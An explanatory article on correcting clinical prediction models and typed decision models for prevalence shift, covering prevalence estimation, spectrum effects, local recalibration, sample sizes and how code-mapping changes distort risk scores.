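The operator can ask the developer about class weights, or work out the built-in prevalence from a sample with known outcomes, such as the developer's test set. The method is to find the constant k that, added to every log-odds, makes the average probability equal to the share of the sample with the condition. Then, as long as the calibration slope is near 1,

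logit(built-in prevalence) = logit(sample prevalence) − k

If k is −2.944 in a sample with a prevalence of 5%, the built-in prevalence is 50%.

The model's average prediction can't safely be used as its built-in prevalence. On the developers' test set, EchoNext-Mini's average prediction for a narrowed aortic valve was 34%, below the built-in 50%, because most of those patients had healthy valves and the model gave many of them low probabilities. Using 34% as the built-in prevalence would make every patient's adjusted odds about 1.9 times too high.

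### Models with no training prevalence

Some systems have no training prevalence for the task they perform. A typed decision model, for example, takes a text and a list of options written by the user and returns a probability for each option. A bank might use one to sort messages into complaints, payment questions and so on without giving it any past examples.

Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, studied three such models: the commercial model Jev, released in September 2026, and the open models Tev1-4B and Nimble-9B. Instead of a training prevalence, they used the model's average prediction over a set of development examples, which they call the implicit prior. Calculating it requires no labels.

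The study used five public datasets and changed the mix of classes by resampling the test examples. It estimated the new mix from Jev's unlabelled outputs by expectation-maximisation (explained below) and used that estimate to correct the probabilities. Calibration error here is the average gap between the probability the model gives its top choice and how often that choice is right.

| Dataset | Options per decision | Jev's error before any shift, in points | Effect of the correction after the shift, in points |
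|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, requests to an assistant | 18–19 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| HWU64, requests to a home assistant | 21–22 | 3.6 | +0.1 |
| TREC-6, types of question | 6 | 4.2 | −1.1 |
| FPB, sentiment of financial news | 3 | 9.5 | −2.7 |
| HateXplain, hateful or offensive posts | 3 | 27.9 | −1.8 |

Only the improvements on FPB and HateXplain were statistically significant after allowing for the number of tests. On both datasets the implicit prior was far from the true class shares. In FPB, for example, Jev put 41% of its probability on neutral news, but 59.5% of the development examples were neutral.

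The old shares in the correction have to be the ones that the model's outputs imply (the implicit prior). Using them lowered Jev's calibration error on shifted FPB data from 0.107 to 0.089, while using the true shares raised it to 0.172. With the true shares, the correction counts the model's bias against "neutral" as a change in the news itself.

This differs from the case of EchoNext-Mini, where the average prediction was the wrong number to use, because the two corrections have to fix different things. A correction based on the implicit prior leaves the probabilities almost unchanged if the mix of cases has not changed since the development set. It can adjust for a later change, but not for any earlier error. On HateXplain, most of the error was there from the start, so the correction reduced it only from 0.271 to 0.254 under shift. A recalibration that also used labelled development examples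 reduced it to 0.071.

Rounding also limits what a prevalence correction can do. Jev outputs probabilities rounded to two decimals, and on 0.4% to 7% of test examples, depending on the dataset, it gave the correct answer a probability of exactly zero. A prevalence correction cannot raise a probability of zero, so an operator should apply the correction before the system rounds its output.

Iqbal and colleagues changed only the class frequencies, so the stable-groups assumption held by design. They call their results an optimistic case for this kind of correction.

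### Whose prevalence to enter

The local prevalence has to describe the people who reach the system, who rarely resemble the surrounding community. In Otabor and colleagues' Boston sample, nearly half of the patients had structural heart disease because doctors had already selected them for a heart scan. Prevalence was 37% among outpatients and 54% among patients on the wards or in intensive care, and it rose with age from 32% in patients under 65 to 70% in those 80 or older.

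A hospital that ran the model on every electrocardiogram could not simply enter 47% as the local prevalence, because that figure excludes patients whose doctors saw no reason for a scan. A figure from a community survey would probably be much too low. Entering a separate prevalence for each age group could count age twice, since the model already uses age.

Operators usually have four sources to choose from.

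| Source | People it covers | Usual problem |
|---|---|---|
| Community survey | Mostly people who never reach the system | Too low for patients whom doctors have referred |
| Laboratory summary | People whom doctors chose to test | Out of date, or too high if the system also assesses untested people |
| Coded diagnoses | Patients with a completed record | Missing entries look like healthy patients |
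| The model's unlabelled outputs | The people the system assesses | Wrong if the model is miscalibrated or the patient groups differ |

Laboratory summaries match the right group most closely when the system assesses the same people the laboratory tests, as ARMD-Predict does. Even then, a summary may count a patient with several tests more than once, and last year's figure may be out of date.

Coded diagnoses depend on what staff write down. In the Boston data, the field for the severity of a narrowed aortic valve was blank in 88.5% of scans. EchoNext-Mini's developers treat a blank as "no disease". When Otabor and colleagues used the scans' measurements to fill the gaps, they found 278 more cases, roughly 12% of the total. Staff had completed the field for fluid around the heart in only a minority of scans, so the 0.6% in the first table may be too low.

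If none of these sources is reliable, an operator can at least test a range of values. *An open-source, configurable machine learning pipeline for predicting blood culture outcomes* describes software that keeps sensitivity and specificity fixed and recalculates a model's results for assumed prevalences from 5% to 15%. It uses a range because the share of blood cultures that grow bacteria varies between settings. For the tool in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 87%, 20% of alerts would be correct at a prevalence of 5% and 46% at 15%. The calculation applies only if the cutoff moves with the probabilities, so that the tool still alerts for the same patients.

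### Estimating prevalence from the model's own outputs

The fourth source needs no labels and covers exactly the right people, but the operator can't estimate local prevalence by simply counting alerts. The tool in the earlier example, with a built-in prevalence of 20% and a cutoff of 0.30, would alert for 16% of patients at a hospital where 5% have the condition, and most of those alerts would be false. Averaging the uncorrected probabilities gives 15%, which is hardly better.

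Confusion-matrix estimation corrects the count for the tool's known errors. If π is the local prevalence, alerts come from two groups:

share of alerts = sensitivity × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)

The operator knows the share of alerts and takes the two rates from the validation study. Solving for π gives

π = (share of alerts − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the example this is (16.0 − 13.4) / (65.2 − 13.4), or 5%. With more than two classes there is one such equation for each class, and the operator solves them together by inverting the confusion matrix. This table shows how often the model predicts each class for cases of each true class. The same arithmetic can correct a count of coded diagnoses if someone has checked a sample of records to measure how often the codes are wrong.

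The division magnifies any error in the numerator. The margin of error from chance alone is about 1.4 percentage points either way with 10,000 patients and about 4.4 points with 1,000, which is almost as large as the prevalence itself. A small difference between sites also distorts the estimate. If healthy patients at the new hospital trigger alerts 15% of the time instead of 13.4%, the estimate becomes 8%. If the tool's sensitivity is only slightly above its false-positive rate, the estimate is close to meaningless and can even be negative.

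Expectation-maximisation, or EM, uses the probabilities instead of the alerts. Saerens and colleagues proposed it for this purpose in 2002. The operator starts with a guess, usually the built-in prevalence, and repeats two steps:

1. Correct every patient's probability to the guessed prevalence.
2. Average the corrected probabilities and use the result as the next guess.

In the example, the guesses go from 20% to 15.2%, 12.3% and 10.4%, and after about 20 rounds they are within 0.2 points of the true 5%. The process stops there because correct probabilities average to the prevalence, so another round changes nothing.

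EM depends heavily on calibration. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, explain that EM is sure to reach the true prevalence only if every class probability is correct. Suppose the example tool had a built-in prevalence of 50%, as EchoNext-Mini appears to, but the software used 20%. The odds for every corrected probability would then be four times too high, which would push each new guess upwards. At a hospital where 5% of patients have the condition, EM would settle at about 70%.

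Confusion-matrix estimation would still give 5% in that case, because it uses measured error rates and does not need accurate probabilities. If the two methods disagree widely, the model is probably miscalibrated. EM is often the better choice after recalibration, and Zhang and colleagues cite comparisons in which it then consistently beat confusion-matrix methods. Their own method requires less strict calibration and did better than EM, but they tested it only on handwritten digits and small photographs.

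Both methods rely on the stable-groups assumption, so they attribute any change in the scores to a change in prevalence. If a hospital buys a new scanner that raises everyone's scores, both methods will report more disease. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* describes a method that instead assumes prevalence is roughly the same at both sites, so it removes the rise as an effect of the scanner. Either assumption could be right, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. The method's developers advise against using it automatically when the cause of a change is unknown. *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets* states more generally that predictions usually cannot be corrected for a new site without assumptions about what has changed.

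The categories may also differ between sites. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) reports a case in which one class could not occur under the new site's labelling standard. The estimation methods did not detect this, and the researchers concluded that such information has to come from the site's documentation.

Godau and colleagues made estimating the local prevalence the first step of a workflow for medical image models. The operator then recalibrates the model to match the estimate, using only the developer's labelled cases. Next, the operator chooses performance measures that reflect the local prevalence and sets the decision rule from the costs of errors. The last step, validation on local cases, is the only one that needs local labels. Because the middle steps use the same estimate, an error in it affects the probabilities,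 the decisions and the expected performance.

Their extended study, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), again covered 30 medical classification tasks. It confirmed that ignoring a change in prevalence does harm, and found that operators can estimate prevalence "accurately and reliably" from the data. This is encouraging for sites that differ only in prevalence, but it is weaker evidence for a hospital with different scanners and referral habits, where an estimate can be wrong yet look just as precise.

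### When the entered prevalence is wrong

The earlier mistake of entering 10% when the true prevalence is 5% replaces odds of 1 to 19 with odds of 1 to 9. This inflates every patient's odds by a factor of 19/9, or about 2.1.

| True risk | Risk the tool displays |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% |
| 8.3% | 16% |
| 30% | 48% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 90% | 95% |

With a cutoff of 0.30, the tool now alerts for anyone with a true risk of 17% or more. Among 10,000 patients, it finds about 220 of the 500 cases instead of 129, but false alarms rise from about 150 to 470. Each extra case found brings 3.5 more false alarms, although the hospital in the example had decided that one missed case was only as bad as 2.3 false alarms.

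An error in the built-in prevalence also multiplies the odds, and the two errors can combine. If the administrator also entered a built-in prevalence of 20% for a model whose true figure was 50%, the odds would be about 8.4 times too high. The system would then show a risk of 16% for a patient whose true risk is 2.2%.

An operator can do a first check without outcome data by averaging the displayed probabilities over recent patients. If both prevalences are right and the model is calibrated, the average should be close to the local prevalence entered. In the example with the correct built-in figure and 10% entered, the average is 8.8%, and over 10,000 patients that gap is too large to be chance. The check shows that something is wrong but can't identify the cause. The 8.8% is also a poor estimate of the true prevalence, because it is only the first step of EM, which would continue down to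 5%. With recorded outcomes, the operator can see the error directly, because the average predicted probability is 8.8% but only 5% of patients have the condition.

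## When patients differ between sites: testing the adjustment on local outcomes

Recorded outcomes can also expose errors that no choice of prevalence would fix. If the stable-groups assumption holds, the model's original scores are distributed the same way at both sites among sick patients and among healthy patients, so a given cutoff has the same sensitivity and specificity at both. An introductory article, *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, calls sensitivity and specificity "inherently stable measures of test performance", although it adds that they can vary with prevalence in practice. They sometimes vary a great deal between hospitals.

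### Why sensitivity and specificity move with prevalence

A hospital where a condition is rarer often sees milder cases of it. Family doctors send patients to a specialist clinic when the symptoms are worrying, so the clinic sees more disease and more advanced disease. The clinic's patients without the disease also differ from healthy people elsewhere, because many had symptoms that resembled it. Treatment can widen the gap between sites. If patients at one hospital arrive already taking drugs that lower fever or blood pressure, the model receives milder readings from people who are just as ill. Statisticians call the resulting change in a test's accuracy the spectrum effect.

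The hospital in the earlier example, with a prevalence of 5%, moved its cutoff to 0.083 so that the tool would alert for the same patients as before. The hospital expects a sensitivity of 65%, as at the developer's site. If half the developer's cases were severe and half mild, that figure could be the average of 85% for severe cases and 45% for mild ones. If only a fifth of this hospital's cases are severe, its sensitivity would then be 53%, and the tool would miss 235 of the 500 cases instead of 174.

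The mix of patients without the disease can change in the same way. Suppose the tool raises a false alarm for 30% of those who have a similar illness and for 6% of the rest. If three in ten of these patients had a similar illness at the developer's site, the false-positive rate there was about 13%. If only one in ten does at the local hospital, the rate falls to about 8%, and the hospital gets around 800 false alarms instead of 1,270. Staff would see fewer and more reliable alerts, even though the tool misses more cases than expected.

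*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes a simulation with the same pattern. The researchers changed the prevalence by shifting the average of an underlying measurement while keeping the threshold fixed. As prevalence fell, sensitivity fell and specificity rose. Each varied by 30%, and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold, although the prevalence correction treats them as constant. The article also gives the example of a diabetes test designed to screen people without symptoms. If family doctors first try it on patients with symptoms or risk factors, they will find a higher sensitivity and a lower specificity than the developers did.

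An operator can sometimes detect such a change before collecting any outcomes. Under the stable-groups assumption, the share of patients who trigger an alert is a weighted average of the developer's false-positive rate and sensitivity, so it must lie between 13.4% and 65.2%. At the hospital with the milder cases, the share is about 11%, and confusion-matrix estimation, which solves for the prevalence from that share, gives an impossible −5%. When it comes from thousands of patients, such a result is good evidence that the groups differ. A plausible prevalence is much weaker evidence that they are the same, because many combinations of changes leave the share of alerts between those limits.

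An operator who has local outcome data can test the adjustment directly. The operator splits local patients into those with and without the condition, then compares each group's scores with the developer's figures for the same group.

### What Epic's models show about differences between hospitals

The two studies of Epic's end-of-life index amount to a test of this kind, because both used the same cutoff. Sensitivity was much higher among patients with metastatic cancer than among older adults in general, and specificity was much lower. The figures Patel and colleagues tabulate can also be used to check the prevalence formula. Among the older adults, 2.7% had the outcome and 22% of alerts were right. If sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, about 75% of alerts would have been right at the cancer clinic, where prevalence was 23.2%, but only 38% were.

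Patel and colleagues pooled 22 studies of Epic's models and found wide variation between sites for all five models that had more than one study. Chance could not explain at least 93% of the variation in AUROC. That percentage tends to be high whenever the studies are large, so the range of AUROCs is more informative. In one network of nine hospitals, the first version of Epic's sepsis model had AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of admissions, had the two lowest AUROCs, and the two with the least sepsis had some of the highest.

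Prevalence can differ without such a change. At the University of Michigan, Epic's deterioration index had the same AUROC, 0.80, for patients with COVID-19 (20.6% of whom deteriorated) and for other patients (4.2% of whom did). A hospital can't tell from the two prevalences alone which of these situations it is in.

The newer sepsis model varied in a similar way across the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. In this table, the model catches 60% of sepsis cases at each health system's cutoff.

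| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Cases that began in the emergency department | AUROC | Specificity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 39% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 44% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 72% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 60% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet a larger share of MetroHealth's alerts were correct. If the model had had the same sensitivity and specificity at MetroHealth as at Michigan, only about 6% of its alerts there would have been correct. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognising sepsis already present on arrival than sepsis that develops in hospital, which is more complex. The two health systems with the lower AUROCs contributed data only from large referral hospitals, where sepsis was more common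 and started later. Four health systems are too few to separate these explanations.

Epic responds to such variation with localisation, in which a health system retrains the model on its own records. The first version of the sepsis model used the same coefficients everywhere, while the second is "locally trained", according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Epic recommends at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters for local training. After the meta-analysis appeared, an Epic spokesperson said in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies covered first-generation models, and that localisation of the current sepsis model was designed to address differences between sites.

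Wong and colleagues ran both versions of Epic's model on the same patients, and the newer one did better at every site and every threshold. The AUROC range rose from 0.65–0.84 to 0.82–0.92. It is unknown how much of that gain came from localisation, because Epic had also replaced a regression with a set of decision trees and addressed several problems with the original design. All four systems had localised the newer model before using it, so nobody could compare it with the version Epic supplies.

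The measured accuracy may also be somewhat too high. The newer model's alerts were live during the study and may have led doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics, which were part of the study's definition of sepsis. The researchers found no clear rise in recorded sepsis, which is some reassurance. Even with localisation, the four systems needed very different cutoffs to find the same share of cases, so a localised model still needs to be tested locally.

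### One prevalence for several groups of patients

A prevalence that is correct for a whole hospital can be wrong for most of its patients. Suppose the hospital with 500 cases among 10,000 patients has 260 of them among 2,000 emergency patients (13%) and 240 among 8,000 clinic patients (3%). The model's inputs don't include the patient's department, and an administrator enters the overall prevalence of 5% for everyone.

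A patient with a displayed risk of 8.3% then has a true risk of about 5% in a clinic and 20% in the emergency department. If sick patients have the same distribution of scores in both departments, and healthy patients do too, the hospital-wide calibration is perfect at every level of risk. Only checking each department separately reveals the errors. Entering each department's own prevalence would fix them here, but only because the model doesn't already use the department or anything closely related to it.

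The same problem occurs on a national scale. In *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) tested a model that predicts the risk of dying within five years of being diagnosed with this lung disease. They fitted it to 55,593 patients in England diagnosed between 2004 and 2012, then tested it on 10,907 patients diagnosed over roughly the next two years. It predicted that 76% would survive, and 79% did. They also tested regional versions, each fitted without patients from the region it was tested on. In London, the predicted survival was 75%, but 81% survived. In the North East, both figures were 75%.

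A national correction would add about three percentage points to every region's predicted survival. That would remove only half of London's error and create a three-point error in the North East. However, the North East sample had only 235 patients, and the margin of error on its average calibration included the national shift. The region may therefore have needed the same correction as the rest of the country. It is hardest to tell whether a separate setting is needed for small groups, which are often the groups for which a hospital would most like one.

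### A shift in level and a change in predictor effects

Many prediction models have the form

log-odds = a + b₁ × (first input) + b₂ × (second input) + …

where each b is the effect of one input. If the local patients differ only in a, everyone's log-odds are off by the same amount, and adding a constant repairs the predictions. This is a shift in level. If the b's differ, the size of the error depends on the patient's inputs, so a constant can make the average right while leaving individual patients wrong.

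*Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prostate cancer risk model developed on data from a screening trial. Trial staff asked every participant about cancer in the family and recorded even minor cases in distant relatives. In ordinary practice, doctors tend to record a family history only if it is striking, such as an aggressive cancer in a close relative, so a recorded family history is a stronger sign of risk there than in the trial.

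Suppose the model multiplies the odds of cancer by 2.7 for patients with a family history, but in local records their odds are 5 times as high as other patients'. One patient in five has a recorded history, and the true risks are 36% for these patients and 10% for the rest. Correcting the average prediction with a constant gives the two groups predicted risks of 27% and 12%. The average is now right, but the predicted risk for patients with a family history is still a quarter too low.

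In *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026) studied 25,344 admissions to 34 intensive care units in and around Silesia, Poland, between 2010 and 2020. The link with death changed over time for 22 of 48 recorded characteristics. The odds of dying for patients admitted with circulatory failure were 3.0 times those of other patients at the start of the period and 4.8 times at the end. High blood pressure was at first associated with a lower risk of death and later with a slightly higher one, while the share of patients with that recorded diagnosis rose from 38% to 61%. The researchers think it more likely that the diagnosis had come to cover a different group of patients than that the disease had changed.

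Liberski and colleagues tested whether an old model would still work after these shifts. Four times, they fitted a model to earlier admissions and applied it to the next period. The AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.80 and the calibration slope between 0.99 and 1.19, so the model's weights were still reasonably good relative to one another. In the last period, however, the model predicted that 44.4% of patients would die, and 40.5% did. Lowering every patient's log-odds by about 0.2 would remove most of that error.

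The result is encouraging for simple corrections, but it concerns change over time in one region, and hospitals in different countries may differ in other ways. The effects of some inputs also changed, even though the slope was near 1. After the researchers adjusted for the other characteristics, 15 of 37 still had a changing link with death. These changes apparently offset one another in the overall slope, but they can't do so for a patient who has only one of those characteristics.

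A slope far from 1 can also be misleading. When Pardo and colleagues retrained their mortality model on four intensive-care databases, the calibration slopes were between 2.78 and 3.53. Where a model put one patient's odds of dying at 2.7 times another's, the actual ratio was between 16 and 34. The training method, which gave deaths extra weight, is a more likely cause than inputs having different effects in different countries. Each model had already learned from local data, and the highest slope was in the Boston database on which the researchers had originally built the model. The slopes of the discharge models, for which the researchers describe no such weighting, were between 0.81 and 1.01.

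Pardo and colleagues' model of discharge within 48 hours is better evidence that effects can differ. It had an AUROC of 0.72 in Boston, but only 0.55 to 0.65 when they ran it unchanged on the other three databases. New models trained on each of those databases reached 0.72 to 0.82. The researchers think the original model did worse there because the timing of discharge depends on free beds, unit policy and national practice as well as on the patient's condition. No prevalence setting could have fixed the model's performance there, because it ranked the patients badly.

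### The case for recalibrating on local outcomes

An operator with local outcomes doesn't have to assume that the groups are stable. It can fit

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

to its own patients and use the result in place of the original probability. Fixing b at 1 gives a constant correction based on outcomes. Estimating both numbers also corrects predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough. In either case the ranking stays the same, as long as b is positive, and the effects of the inputs relative to one another don't change. Recalibration therefore can't repair the prostate model's treatment of family history or make a poor ranking good.

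Pardo and colleagues describe how a hospital's own data team could do this by fitting the two numbers to 6 to 12 months of past admissions. The team needs only the predictions and outcomes the hospital already holds, not access to the model's weights or the developer's data. Someone else can check the work from the two numbers and a few summary statistics.

The main argument for this approach is that it adjusts to local patients' outcomes, whatever caused them. In Innsbruck, adjusting to local outcomes would have lowered the probabilities that the prevalence correction would have wrongly raised. In the COPD study, recalibration reduced the average error for the later patients almost to zero and left the AUROC at about 0.79. Elayan and colleagues estimated these results on the same patients they used for recalibration, and adjusted statistically for the resulting optimism. A hospital can get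 more convincing evidence by recalibrating on one period and testing on the next.

### Whether to find the cause first

Swaminathan and colleagues argue that hospitals and researchers are too quick to recalibrate models. They call it "reflexive recalibration" when someone mathematically adjusts a model in response to poor calibration without considering the cause. In their main example, Hospital B tests a model of cancer recurrence built at Hospital A, finds that its probabilities are wrong, and recalibrates it. The probabilities are wrong because the two hospitals' pathologists grade tumours differently.

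The calibration statistics alone don't show whether the new version is an improvement. If most other hospitals grade the way Hospital A does, the recalibrated model will be worse for them than the original. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's grading, the recalibrated model will soon be wrong at Hospital B too. A hospital that knew the cause could choose the right version without collecting new data each time.

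In some published cases, researchers have looked for the cause of a model's errors. One model overestimated the risk of delirium in intensive care, probably because units differed in whom they admitted and how they sedated patients. Another underestimated the risk of prostate cancer, partly because doctors had started taking twelve tissue samples per biopsy instead of six. Two dementia models remained inaccurate after researchers refitted the intercept, because some predictors had different effects in an older population, and changing a constant does not correct for that.

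They also question what "local" should mean. Patients in London may differ more from those in North East England than from those in Paris. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, so a separate validation study for each would be impractical.

The argument is stronger against publishing a recalibrated model for others to use than against a hospital changing its own settings. If Hospital B's grading is unusual but stable, the recalibrated model works better for its patients than the original does, and harm arises only if other hospitals adopt it. For an operator, the serious risks are that the cause of the local difference is about to disappear, or that the recorded outcomes are wrong. For example, if staff record only half of the cases of a condition, recalibrating on those records would lower a patient's displayed risk from a correct 30%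 to about 15%, and a tool with a 30% cutoff would stop alerting for that patient.

Waiting can also harm patients. Swaminathan and colleagues themselves describe a heart attack model whose probabilities are 20 times too low. A patient with a 40% risk would be told 2% and would go without preventive treatment. This would keep happening to new patients if the hospital left the tool running while it investigated. The hospital could switch the tool off in the meantime, but then patients would lose whatever benefit its ranking provided.

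The disagreement is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The paper accepts recalibration once someone has considered the cause, and it describes even a partial understanding as useful. A hospital can check within days whether the outcome has the same definition as in the developer's study, whether its records are complete, and whether all the inputs are reaching the model. If it finds no fault and the error is large, a provisional recalibration is probably better for patients than a long wait. The hospital should keep looking for the cause and reverse the change if the cause goes away. If an input has stopped arriving, the hospital should restore it, because recalibration would make the average prediction look right but leave the ranking of patients damaged.

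### How many local patients it takes

A local test can be too small to settle anything. If 5% of patients have the condition, a sample of 500 contains about 25 cases. A tool that detects 20 of them has an observed sensitivity of 80%, and the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25) = 0.16

The true sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from about 64% to 96%. For a subgroup containing half the cases, the margin is about 22 points either way.

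The next table extends the calculation to larger samples and to calibration. The calibration columns use the earlier example of a well-calibrated tool with an AUROC of 0.86, again at a prevalence of 5%. The average error is a factor in the odds, so 1.25 means the true odds could be 1.25 times higher or lower than the estimate.

| Patients with known outcomes | Cases | Margin on a sensitivity of 80% | Margin on the average error | Margin on the slope |
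|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | ±16 points | factor of 1.55 | ±0.33 |
| 2,000 | 100 | ±8 points | factor of 1.25 | ±0.16 |
| 5,000 | 250 | ±5 points | factor of 1.15 | ±0.10 |
| 15,000 | 750 | ±3 points | factor of 1.08 | ±0.06 |

Small samples are still useful for finding large errors. If a tool keeps a built-in prevalence of 20% where 5% of patients have the condition, its odds will be nearly five times too high. A hospital could easily see that error with 500 patients, but it could not reliably tell a slope of 0.8 from a slope of 1.

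The hospital also needs outcomes for patients who did not trigger an alert. Following up only the alerts shows how many were correct, but not how many cases the tool missed. At the 5% hospital with the cutoff at 0.083 and stable groups, about 8,400 of 10,000 patients trigger no alert, and 174 of them have the condition. If staff check a random 400 of these patients, they will find about eight cases. An estimate based on so few cases leaves the sensitivity uncertain, between roughly 53% and 85%, even if staff have checked every alert.

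Many hospitals have too few patients to do much better. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, studied a score that predicts readmission or death within 30 days. A network in Tennessee uses it at one large city hospital and two smaller hospitals in mostly rural areas. The researchers calculated how many patients each hospital would need for recalibration under published statistical guidelines, and compared this with the number available in a year.

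| Hospital | Patients needed | Patients available |
|---|---|---|
| City hospital | about 14,200 | about 42,300 |
| Larger rural hospital | about 16,500 | about 3,200 |
| Smaller rural hospital | about 15,300 | about 900 |

The requirements are high partly because the score separates patients poorly, with AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.68. When most predictions are close together, estimating the slope takes many patients.

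Pooling the three hospitals' data met the target but did not solve the problem, because the city hospital supplied between 88% and 97% of the pooled patients each year. The result was almost the same as using the city hospital's recalibration everywhere. Recalibrating on each rural hospital's own patients brought the average closer to ideal, but the results varied more from year to year. The researchers also tried duplicating records until each hospital reached the required number. This worked at the larger rural hospital but failed at the smaller one, probably because the copies added no new information and the recalibration overfitted the few hundred patients there.

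Brown and colleagues then used a public intensive-care database to test whether artificial patient records could fill the gap. They grouped hospitals by size and region and scored each recalibration by its distance from a perfect intercept and slope, so lower scores are better. These are the results for the smallest hospitals in each of two regions.

| Source of the recalibration | South | Northeast |
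|---|---|---|
| Largest hospitals' patients | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| All hospitals' patients | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| The smallest hospitals' own patients | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Artificial records, best of three methods | 0.39 | 0.53 |

The researchers are optimistic about artificial records, and the best result in the Northeast came from a method not shown in the table, which mixed artificial records with duplicated real ones. In the South, though, the small hospitals did best with the pooled real data from all hospitals. Even without added records, the small hospitals in the Northeast did better with their own patients than with the largest hospitals' patients or the pooled data, although they had only 1,158 patients and the guidelines asked for 4,645. Falling short of the guideline is therefore a reason to test a local recalibration on later patients rather than to rule it out.

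With very few patients, it is safer to estimate one or two numbers than to build a new model. In the COPD study, a model built only on the 235 patients in the North East sample had a calibration slope of 0.29 and an AUROC of 0.73 there, compared with 1.01 and 0.79 for the model from the other regions. Adding a constant to a model fitted mainly or entirely on other regions' patients did not lower the AUROC and kept the average error close to zero, although the original probabilities for the North East had needed no correction.

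## Changing codes, mappings and outcome definitions

Prevalence corrections and recalibration adjust the model's score, so neither can restore information that was missing when the model calculated it. A change of codes can remove that information even if nobody touches the tool's settings. Hospital staff tend to call all changes to codes, mappings and outcome definitions "terminology", whether they are harmless edits or leave the hospital with a different system.

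### Four changes called terminology

| Change | Example | Model's inputs | Validated performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New display label | "Heart attack" becomes "myocardial infarction" and the code stays the same | Identical | Still applies |
| One-to-one code replacement | Code 40 becomes code 7099 | Identical if every table and rule accepts the new code | Still applies if the replacement is complete |
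| Mapping that merges or splits concepts | One code replaces separate codes for mild and severe disease | Can differ for some patients | Needs a new test |
| New outcome definition | Sepsis counts from a confirmed diagnosis instead of the first suspicion | Identical | Describes a different outcome |

A new display label changes only the words on the screen, so every score stays the same unless the system takes the label as input, as systems that use language models may. Rewording a label can also gradually change which patients receive a code, because clinicians choose codes by their labels.

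A one-to-one replacement is equally harmless in principle. The system has to map the new code to the old concept and keep the old code's mapping, because older records still contain the old code.

A split concept is usually easier to handle than a merged one. If a new vocabulary divides one concept into several, the hospital can map all the new codes back to the old concept and the model's inputs stay the same. A merger loses the distinction between the old concepts. Suppose a model adds 1.2 to the log-odds for severe kidney disease and 0.4 for mild disease, and the new vocabulary has one code for both. Mapping that code to severe disease gives patients with mild disease 2.2 times the correct odds, while mapping it to mild disease gives patients with severe disease less than half the correct odds.

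Both problems occur in real mappings. *Bridging the EHR Divide* (2026) describes a mapping from an American set of patient records to the codes of NHIRD, Taiwan's national insurance database. Several American concepts could map to the same Taiwanese one, while others mapped to several types of code. The researchers counted these collisions but did not establish whether the mappings were medically correct. Some concepts have no match. *Bridging openEHR and OMOP* (2026) reports that 25 of 291 main fields in a library of mappings between two health-record standards led to "concept 0", which means no match.

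Software can propose mappings, but someone has to check them. *Managing Map Cardinality in Automatic Disease Classification Mapping* (2026) tested automatic matching between versions of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard list of diagnosis codes. For infectious diseases, 55% to 70% of the proposed matches were correct, and the software found 74% to 81% of the correct matches. Some of the matches counted as errors were broader versions of the right code. These are less serious translation errors, but a broader code merges narrower ones and can still lose a distinction that a model needs.

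A new outcome definition changes which alerts count as correct, but not the scores or alerts themselves. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) attributes at least part of a drop in the measured performance of Epic's sepsis model to a more careful definition of sepsis in the new data. A hospital that adopts a new definition may therefore see a tool's accuracy change immediately.

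### What one missing code does to a patient's risk

Suppose a previous stroke adds 1.2 to a patient's log-odds in a logistic model, and the records department replaces the stroke code with one missing from the mapping table. The software finds no match and sets the predictor to zero.

A patient with a true risk of 30% has a log-odds of −0.85. Without the 1.2 for a previous stroke, the log-odds is −2.05, so the tool displays a risk of 11% and an alert with a 30% cutoff doesn't fire. The software gives no error message, because a record with a missing stroke code looks the same as the record of a patient who has never had a stroke.

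Suppose a fifth of the hospital's patients have had a stroke and have a true risk of 30%, while everyone else has a true risk of 11%. The average true risk is 15%, but after the fault the tool displays 11% for everyone. The hospital compares predictions with outcomes, finds the average prediction too low, and adds a constant of 0.32 to every patient's log-odds.

| State of the tool | Displayed risk, stroke patients | Displayed risk, others | Average displayed risk | True risk that triggers an alert, stroke patients | True risk that triggers an alert, others |
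|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working properly | 30% | 11% | 15% | 30% | 30% |
| Stroke code unmatched | 11% | 11% | 11% | 59% | 30% |
| Constant added | 15% | 15% | 15% | 51% | 24% |

The constant makes the average prediction exactly right, but the model still predicts half the true risk for stroke patients, and they still get no alert. The last two columns also apply to hospitals with a more realistic spread of risks. After the correction, a stroke patient needs a true risk of 51% to trigger an alert, while anyone else needs only 24%, and the hospital chose neither threshold.

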